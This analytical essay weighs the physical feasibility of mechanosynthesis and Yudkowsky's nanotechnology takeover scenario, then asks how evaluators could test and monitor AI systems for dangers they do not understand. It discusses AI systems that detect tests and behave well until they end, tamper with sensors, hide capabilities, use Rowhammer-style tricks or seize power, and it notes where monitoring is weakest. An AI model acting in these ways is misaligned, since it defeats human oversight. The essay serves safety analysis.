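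Some patterns have become large. In 2016 a team at Delft University of Technology stored a kilobyte of data at 77 kelvin by moving about 8,000 chlorine atoms on copper. The process has also been partly automated. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) trained an AI system to arrange 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper (*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*), but a person had to step in whenever the tip changed shape. Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, reports that this took more than 25 hours, or about 40 minutes per molecule.

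None of these experiments built anything in three dimensions, and diamond proved much harder. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two American supporters of Drexler's ideas, published designs for a set of nine tools for building diamond. They had used about 100,000 hours of processor time to check 65 reaction sequences, including hundreds of possible side reactions. The same year Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticized the field, won a five-year British government grant to try mechanosynthesis in the laboratory. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth mechanically at 5 kelvin, but built nothing from diamond.

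Part of the difficulty is that an experimenter seldom knows exactly how the last few atoms of a metal tip are arranged, and those atoms can shift during the work. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of research by Moriarty's group and describes the probe as an "active participant rather than passive observer". In one case the group saw bright lines between neighbouring molecules exactly where they expected weak hydrogen bonds. Other physicists then showed that movement of the end of the probe could produce almost all such features.

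### Tools made of single molecules

The best experiments so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that employs or works with Freitas and Merkle. It has patents on the methods and receives money from the Canadian government. CBN avoided the problem of the unknown tip by reversing the usual arrangement. Its researchers fix tall molecules to a silicon surface and move a second, flat-topped piece of silicon above them. Each molecule acts as a tip that can image the silicon overhead and add or remove atoms there. The researchers know the molecule's structure because chemists made it to a design. After using one molecule, they move the silicon to another.

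Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms from chosen places. They set the voltage to zero and brought the surfaces together 0.05 nanometres at a time until the hydrogen moved to the molecule, which happened in 27 of 28 trials. They calculated that the hydrogen has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electron volts when the surfaces are further apart, and that the barrier disappears when they are close enough. CBN usually works at 4 kelvin, where the typical thermal energy is thousands of times smaller than that barrier, so the mechanical movement made the reaction happen. Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together could not produce precise chemistry was therefore wrong for at least this reaction.

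In May 2026 the company reported adding atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon at 4 kelvin. They arranged nine pairs in an X, and single pairs stayed in place for days to weeks. They also added a second pair to one already on the surface, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

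Making two such chains side by side took four additions, which worked 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time across many attempts. Without correction, a whole sequence would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, a sequence of 1,000 steps would almost never succeed, and Drexler's assembler has a billion atoms. His target error rate, one in 10¹⁵ operations, is more than ten trillion times lower than CBN's best error rate for adding carbon.

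*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) showed that chemists can improve reliability by redesigning the tool. On bare silicon, the original molecule added carbon in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers shortened the molecule's legs and replaced the germanium atom at its centre with carbon, which strengthened one bond. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to cut out a pattern of about ten atoms, and showed they could remove a stray atom left behind by mistake. Even so, 163 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent.

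The same experiments show that calculation can settle little in advance. When the surfaces separate, the carbon's bond to either the tool or the silicon overhead has to break. Using small model molecules, Cowie and colleagues calculated bond strengths of 5.20 electron volts to the tool and 5.14 to the silicon, which would slightly favour leaving the carbon on the tool. In practice, the carbon nearly always transferred to the silicon. Smalley's sticky fingers could have been a problem here, and the researchers had to do the experiment to find out that they weren't.

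All these results come from one company, and its researchers identify what they have made largely by comparing images with simulations. The mistaken hydrogen bonds are a reason to want another laboratory to confirm the results. Cowie and colleagues do offer other evidence, including changes in the tool that match each reaction.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that the fat and sticky fingers "have proved to be design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". Biostasis has a stake in the answer because it publishes on cryonics, the freezing of people who have died so that they might be revived, and hopes that molecular machines will one day repair them. But its conclusion is reasonable for the few reactions tested, and it acknowledges that nobody has reloaded a used tool, run many tools at once or made a large three-dimensional object. The chain of four carbon atoms is also a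 long way from a machine that can make another machine.

### Yudkowsky's lower bound

In *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He says that people have analysed in some detail what is physically attainable, that this alone would be enough to defeat humanity, and that any further discoveries would make the system more powerful. In his scenario, a system designs proteins that assemble into simple machines, and these build stronger ones. The last stage is "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air.

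The argument has a sensible form, since someone who doubts that an AI could find unknown facts might still accept that it could carry out a plan people have already described. But a lower bound has to be something the system could definitely do. Drexler's calculations, if correct, show only that diamond-like machines could exist. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that an AI could build these machines starting from today's equipment, quickly enough and with few enough failures that nobody stops it.

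Yudkowsky recognises part of this difficulty when he writes that training a system through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so any system that succeeded would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere. The field's record is some evidence that this would be hard. Freitas and Merkle had computed hundreds of reaction steps by 2008, and 18 years later experimenters are still finding out which of two bonds breaks. Even a superhuman system would probably need experiments here, and existing ones take place in ultra-high vacuum, a few atoms at a time.

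### "Diamondoid bacteria" and the replies

titotal (2023), the blogger who criticised Yudkowsky's falling apple, also examined this scenario in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, drawing on experience with nanoscale simulations and consulting Moriarty about the experiments. titotal found that "diamondoid bacteria" was Yudkowsky's own term, not the name of anything researchers were trying to build. The relevant research, on the mechanosynthesis of diamond, had produced much theory but no diamond structures, and titotal called it "fairly dead at the moment". titotal did not claim that such machines are impossible, but thought that people would need many decades to develop them and that a hostile AI would have easier options.

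One commenter on *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* replied that at least two private companies, and perhaps three, were pursuing the research. CBN's later papers show that the commenter was right that there was work outsiders could not see, so counting publications had made the field look less active than it was.

A more basic reply is that living cells already do what Yudkowsky describes. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* presents bacteria as tiny machines that take apart the matter around them to copy themselves, so one becomes more than a million after 20 generations. Under good conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* copies itself in about 20 minutes, close to Drexler's figure for an assembler. Each time, it puts tens of billions of atoms in place, not counting its water. Its ribosomes insert a wrong amino acid roughly once in several thousand, but cells check and repair their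 DNA well enough to keep errors to about one in a billion letters or fewer.

Bacteria show that self-copying molecular machines and very low error rates at room temperature are possible, but not that rigid machines could do better than cells. Yudkowsky thinks they could, because a solid held together throughout by strong bonds is much tougher than living tissue and can store and use more energy. Richard Jones's objections apply to this claim. *grey goo is unlikely* adds other objections, including that nothing so small can keep one part much hotter than another, and that a machine built from a rare element would soon run out of it. Algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron, though Yudkowsky's machines would use only common elements.

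Another reader suggested that engineers could combine the two approaches, using floppy, cell-like parts where they work best and rigid ones elsewhere. If that is right, Drexler's machines and living cells are not the only options. Yudkowsky's general argument doesn't depend on diamond. Mirror bacteria would also copy themselves, and although nobody has made one, they are a firmer lower bound than diamondoid bacteria because the warning about them rests on textbook biology.

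### Impossible or neglected?

Forty-five years after Drexler's first paper, nobody has built an assembler. We would expect this if assemblers are impossible, but also if they are possible and hardly anyone has tried to build one. In an estimate published by the Lifeboat Foundation, Freitas and Merkle's research group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, put a serious attempt at 16 years and about $900 million, starting with $1 million to $5 million a year. The group expected to place carbon on a diamond surface within the first five years, and warned that a badly run project could cost ten times as much. No government has funded anything on that scale, so the estimate remains untested.

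Concern for reputation may have added to the neglect. Once a Nobel laureate had dismissed assemblers, a young chemist had good reason to work on something else. But supporters can exaggerate this effect. Many scientists with good equipment study single atoms on surfaces for other reasons. If building diamond atom by atom were easy, one of them would probably have done it by now.

Error rates at different temperatures would be the most useful results for telling the two explanations apart. Drexler's spring formula predicts how quickly thermal errors should increase as a machine warms up. For a tool with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre whose nearest wrong site is 0.15 nanometres away, it predicts about one error in 40,000 tries at 77 kelvin, but about one in 15 at room temperature. CBN's hundred successes at 77 kelvin are therefore almost no evidence about whether the same tool would work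 at room temperature. If stiffer tools kept their errors low as the temperature rose, that would support Drexler's calculation. If errors rose much faster than the formula predicts, or did not fall with greater stiffness, Richard Jones's doubts would look stronger.

Repeating the work on diamond would test his point about surfaces. So would building upwards, because a block of a few hundred atoms, unlike a pattern on a flat crystal, has corners and edges where atoms might rearrange. If neglect is the explanation, more money and laboratories should bring longer sequences and fewer errors. But if several well-funded groups with different tools all stopped at structures of about the same size, it would become more likely that the task is impossible, or at least very difficult. CBN's results favour neglect so far, because one focused company overcame, in a few reactions, what Smalley had called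 fundamental obstacles. They don't yet show whether the same approach could produce a machine.

Evaluators could not have settled the dispute in 2003 by asking the most eminent expert or by checking whether anyone had refuted Drexler. Smalley was confident but partly wrong, and no one has yet built an assembler from Drexler's detailed calculations. An AI system trying to use such machines would face the same uncertainty unless it could calculate far more reliably than people can.

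## Can a test catch a danger whose mechanism the testers do not know?

A medieval observer who saw no reason why an air conditioner should cool a room could still switch it on and feel the cold air. This example counts against the conclusion of the argument about AI, that evaluators cannot write a test for an action that relies on a fact they do not know.

### Testing for mechanisms and testing for outcomes

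In a mechanism test, evaluators list the ways a system could do harm and check each one, as DNA companies do when they compare orders with known dangerous proteins. In an outcome test, they measure something they care about, such as the temperature of a room or the survival of a patient, regardless of what might have changed it. In 1971, the British pharmacologist John Vane explained how aspirin relieves pain, more than seventy years after doctors had learned from their patients that it does.

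Suppose evaluators want to know whether an AI system can read data it has no permission to see. They could put a secret number in a protected part of the computer and ask the system for it. If the system found the number by flipping bits with Rowhammer, the evaluators would learn that the protection had failed even if they had never heard of Rowhammer. So the argument's conclusion holds for tests that look for a particular mechanism, but not for tests that check the outcome.

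Outcome tests have their own weaknesses, and an early air-conditioning gas shows several of them. In 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley demonstrated a new refrigerant, CFC-12, by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it. The gas neither poisoned him nor caught fire, and both results were correct. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that such gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

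No test on a single machine could have shown this damage, which took decades and millions of tonnes of gas, and testers in 1930 had no reason to measure ozone. Because CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century, banning it could not quickly undo the harm.

A hostile AI could also recognise a test and behave well until it was over, or interfere with the measurement, for example by warming the thermometer instead of the room. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, accepts that an AI might tamper with sensors by using facts unknown to people, who might then fail to recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed action for a very long time.

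In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky worries mainly about irreversible harm. He says that people have to succeed on the "first critical try", because a system that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. Evaluators therefore have to test weaker systems, or strong ones in artificial settings. He expects some problems to appear only at full strength, because a weaker system has no real opportunity to overpower its makers.

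### Hanford, 1944

Engineers encountered a hidden effect of scale during the Second World War, when DuPont built the first large reactor for making plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State. Each uranium nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons. For the reaction to continue steadily, on average exactly one of them has to split another nucleus. The rest escape or are absorbed by the cooling water, the metal tubes and other materials, so the designers had few neutrons to spare.

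The physicist John Wheeler worried that one of the substances left over when uranium splits might absorb too many neutrons. Physicists measure this tendency in barns, a unit for the size of the target a nucleus presents. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked with Wheeler, gives the figures in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*. Wheeler calculated that the reactor could tolerate any such substance up to about 150,000 barns. The most absorbent nucleus then known measured about 50,000, so he seemed to have a threefold margin. But xenon-135, one of the leftover substances, measured about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the previous record.

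Wheeler and Babcock had looked for an effect of this kind at a smaller reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to follow small changes when the reactor started or stopped. Babcock needed their goodwill, so he decided not to press them. Decades later, he was still unsure whether he had been right.

Even with better instruments, the effect at Oak Ridge would have been small. According to the Department of Energy's *B Reactor*, that reactor had an initial design power of 1,000 kilowatts, while Hanford's had one of 250,000. A xenon-135 nucleus either decays, with a half-life of about nine hours, or absorbs a neutron first. Once the amount of xenon has settled, the number of neutrons it absorbs for each uranium nucleus that splits is about

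0.066 × φ/(φ + φ₀)

where φ is the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second, and φ₀ is the value at which a xenon nucleus is as likely to absorb a neutron as to decay. The factor 0.066 is the number of xenon-135 nuclei that each split eventually produces. With Babcock's figure for xenon, φ₀ is about 6 × 10¹². If φ is a hundredth of that, xenon absorbs six or seven neutrons for every 10,000 splits. If φ equals φ₀, it absorbs 330. A rough calculation from its power and fuel puts the Hanford reactor at full power close to φ₀, and the one at Oak Ridge far below it.

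The effect was also delayed. Most xenon-135 comes from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of nearly seven hours. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the Hanford reactor ran normally from just after midnight until about 3 a.m. on 27 September 1944, at a higher power than any earlier chain reaction. A three-hour outcome test on the real reactor would have found nothing wrong. After those three hours, the power began to fall, and the reaction eventually stopped. It restarted by itself once enough xenon had decayed.

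This timing helped Wheeler find the cause. He reasoned that some product of the splitting was decaying into a second substance that absorbed neutrons strongly. His group calculated how the power would change for three candidate pairs, and the result for the pair that ended in xenon matched the measurements.

The reactor had room for more fuel because DuPont had enlarged it. Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, explains that the original design had 1,500 fuel tubes because uranium was scarce in 1942 and the designers had only 200 tons to work with. More uranium was available by the time DuPont joined, and the company added 504 tubes. Babcock had argued for the change mainly on ordinary engineering grounds. The aluminium tubes were coming out slightly too large, engineers kept adding holes for instruments, and each change lost neutrons. The factory could still alter the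 reactor's shield with about a week's delay, but the shield would have been hard to alter once it reached Hanford.

According to Atomic Archive, some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious. The participants later disagreed about who deserved credit for the extra tubes. Weinberg had heard that the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested them and that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, made the decision. A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* credits another DuPont man, Hood Worthington, and says that the reactor ran steadily once about 1,950 of its roughly 2,000 channels were in use. That took about 450 of the 504 spare tubes, so a slightly stronger effect would have used them all.

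### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb released about 15 megatons.

About 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers assumed that the lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the fuel produced far more tritium than they had allowed for. The extra fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. The lithium-7 reaction involved no new law of physics, and physicists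 could have measured it beforehand.

The planners relied on distance for safety. The range of a given level of blast grows with the cube root of the energy, so an explosion 2.5 times as large as expected reaches only about 36 per cent further. Nobody died in the blast, but radioactive fallout fell on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, well over 100 kilometres away, and American forces took about two days to evacuate its people. Fallout also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members became ill, and one died that September. Doctors found the first thyroid tumours among the islanders about nine years later. The size of the explosion was only part of the cause, since the wind carried the fallout towards people whom the planners had not moved.

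### Why one margin was enough

DuPont's margin worked because the reactor was short of neutrons and more fuel supplied them. The loss was also limited to 0.066 neutrons per fission, however strongly xenon-135 absorbs, because a xenon-135 nucleus that absorbs a neutron turns into xenon-136, which absorbs hardly any. The neutron loss caused no damage while the engineers looked for the reason, and they could add fuel a few tubes at a time.

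At Bikini the nuclear reaction was over in about a millionth of a second, so nobody could remove fuel to stop it. People downwind were in danger before anyone had measured the explosion, and the exclusion zone was based partly on the yield estimate that turned out to be wrong.

The planners at Bikini would have done better with a crude upper limit than with their best estimate. They expected 6 megatons from 40 per cent of the lithium. If they had assumed that all of it would contribute equally, they would have got 6/0.4, or 15 megatons. The exact match with the actual yield is partly luck, since much of the energy came from uranium, but they could have done this calculation without knowing how lithium-7 might react.

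### Limits that hold whatever the mechanism

Some laws of physics set upper limits of this kind for any machine. A computer that draws one kilowatt cannot release more than 3.6 million joules in an hour, apart from any energy already stored in it. Burning a tenth of a litre of petrol releases about as much, and no discovery about chips would raise the limit. Carroll's argument is a good reason to trust such limits at ordinary energies.

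But harm seldom depends on the energy of the machine that starts it, since a short message can set off a much larger process elsewhere. Evaluators could limit messages too. A system that may give only 20 yes-or-no answers can send one of about a million different messages, which is too little information to specify the design of a new machine. However, this limit covers only the channel the evaluators know about. They would also have to rule out unknown side channels, which requires knowing a great deal about the hardware.

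Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes the most ambitious proposal for limits of this kind. People would write down exactly what a system must never do, and AI would write programs along with mathematical proofs that the programs obey these limits. Special hardware would check the proofs and run only programs whose proofs are valid. DNA synthesisers, drones and the processors that run AI would all work this way. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that evaluations are necessary, but say that evaluations can only show that problems exist, never that there are none.

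They argue that even a superintelligence "can't do what is provably impossible". People would need to understand only the rules and the proof checker, not the programs or the proofs, and one existing checker has just 300 lines of code. They add that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful enough adversary may find it.

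This reasoning is sound for a computer described as a list of states, but a physical computer has properties that the list leaves out. A proof that a program never changes a protected bit assumes that a stored bit stays the same until some program writes to it. Rowhammer breaks that assumption, so the proof can be logically valid and the bit can still change. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this difficulty and mention an attack in which somebody hides a capacitor in a chip and a rare instruction slowly charges it until the chip lets the attacker in. Their list of unsolved problems includes bounding the errors in any mathematical model of a device, proving that sensors are accurate, and detecting every physically possible form of tampering. To detect every form of tampering, engineers would need much of the knowledge that, according to the argument about AI, they lack.

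Dickson doubts that proofs can cover the physical world, and gives the example of the lander that carried the *Perseverance* rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that the lander's software was free of certain kinds of error, but not that its transistors would work or that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By that estimate, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. He also asks how anyone could tell that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof and has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

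Biology is even further from having the necessary models. Dickson notes that in 2022 researchers could simulate 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A reader of Dickson's essay objected that the people it criticised had proposed something narrower, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much more realistic, because the machine only has to compare sequences with a list. But the list would contain only known dangers, so a sequence that was dangerous for an unknown reason would pass even if the machine was proven to check the list correctly.

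Some critics worry about new physics instead. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". This is the lesser problem for ordinary machines, since known physics explains Rowhammer.

Tegmark's demonstrations so far are small. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes taking a neural network that had learned to add numbers, automatically converting what it had learned into an ordinary program, and proving that the program adds any numbers correctly. He also says the law should forbid AGI without quantitative safety limits, as it forbids selling drugs without them. But regulators approve drugs based on trial results, so the comparison supports a weaker standard than proof.

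### Checking an answer without understanding it

Computers checked OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although Impagliazzo found its first version unreadable. The checker only had to confirm that each line followed from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which required no insight into the method. People can check some attacks on ciphers just as easily, by running them and seeing whether they recover the key.

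So people can sometimes use the work of a system that knows more than they do. They still have to make sure that the computer checked the statement they care about, because even a correct proof would not protect them if the safety rule it proved was badly worded.

Yudkowsky argued that people could not check any plan powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. Christiano replied that this is probably wrong, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". His claim fits mathematics best, but it also fits many engineering projects, since someone who could not have designed an engine can still test it.

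But confirming that a plan will do what its maker promises is often much easier than confirming that it will do nothing else. Midgley's gas did everything he promised. A commenter in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an online debate about how Yudkowsky's essay has aged, makes a similar point about a design for tiny machines that destroy AI processors. The commenter says people might eventually understand the design, but could need months or years to be sure that the machines would attack nothing else, and might not have that long.

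### Traces of discovery

Evaluators could also watch for signs that a system is looking for something new. Most discoveries about the physical world require experiments, which leave traces. A system that wanted to make a new organism would have to order DNA, hire a laboratory and repeat failed experiments. An auditor who did not know the goal could still ask who had ordered the chemicals, or why a program was reading the same rows of memory millions of times.

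The atomic bomb shows that such work can be visible without most people recognizing it. About 50,000 people were living at Hanford by the summer of 1944, yet the public did not know what the place was for. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did not know how to build the bomb, but he knew the field well enough to notice in 1942 that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it.

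Computing also leaves a trace, but a less informative one. Records of computing use would show that the system was busy, but not whether it was doing the mathematics its developers had asked for. A large AI company could also easily overlook a project as cheap as Claude's attack on HAWK. Monitoring therefore works best for biology and new materials, where slow experiments would hold a system back anyway. It works least well for mathematics, cryptography and software, and only somewhat better for flaws in a computer that the system already controls.

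### Would the gap in knowledge last?

All these methods would matter less if evaluators soon learned whatever the systems had learned, and Christiano expected something close to this. He thought that before an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would either have caused a disaster in a more ordinary way or have greatly advanced human science. He also doubted that an AI would have to know many things that people don't, because its speed and low cost might change the world well before it understood the world better than people do.

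Yudkowsky suggested that a system might hide how capable it was. Christiano answered that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hold back. A system able to develop nanotechnology would therefore have had predecessors that did something slightly less impressive in public. This argument is good for general abilities but weaker for single facts. A system could do excellent chip research and earn full marks in training without mentioning one flaw that nobody asked about.

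Christiano did not think the danger was small. In the same essay, he says AI systems could disempower people in an abrupt "coup", and that progress from weak to very strong systems might take only a few years. He also lists harmful actions that would have no visible effect for many years, by which time the world might be too complicated for people to judge.

Yudkowsky argues that experience with weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. In *AGI Ruin* he expects that fast gains in ability will break several safety measures at about the same time. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues more cautiously that gradual, predictable improvement could still end in a jump to superintelligence once AI can do research by itself. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that whatever people learn from an AI too weak to kill everyone has to work the first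 time on one strong enough to do so.

Christiano and Yudkowsky have also made forecasts that bear on the dispute. Christiano defines a slow transition as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. A participant in the 2026 debate reports that Christiano now thinks this is only 40 per cent likely. In September 2022, a few months after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky opened a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would find inside a language model a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI researchers and cognitive scientists in 2006. According to another participant, his bets lowered the market's probability to 25 per cent. This suggests that he did not expect people to learn much new by looking inside these systems, though he may only have thought that the patterns would be simple.

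*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says that the sharp jumps Yudkowsky expected have not arrived. A commenter replies that danger can rise suddenly even when ability rises smoothly. Several models in a row might be harmless because none can quite deceive its testers, and then a slightly better one might succeed.

So far people have learned a good deal from AI discoveries. Reviewers turned OpenAI's proof into one that they could follow, and Krenn could apply his program's solution to other problems as soon as he understood it. But even if a system reported every discovery honestly, evaluators would lag behind it, because people need time to check and absorb each result. If a system makes r discoveries a year and evaluators take T years to learn about each one, the system is ahead by about r × T discoveries. With a delay of three months, a system that makes 10 discoveries a year is ahead by two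 or three, and one that makes 1,000 is ahead by 250. Evaluators can keep this lead small only by learning faster as the systems discover faster, perhaps with help from other AI systems that they have reason to trust.

The gap is also easier to close for some facts than for others. Once people understand a new theorem or method of attack, they can use it in every later test. But quirks differ between devices, so engineers who have learned all about one generation of memory chips have to start measuring again when the next goes on sale.
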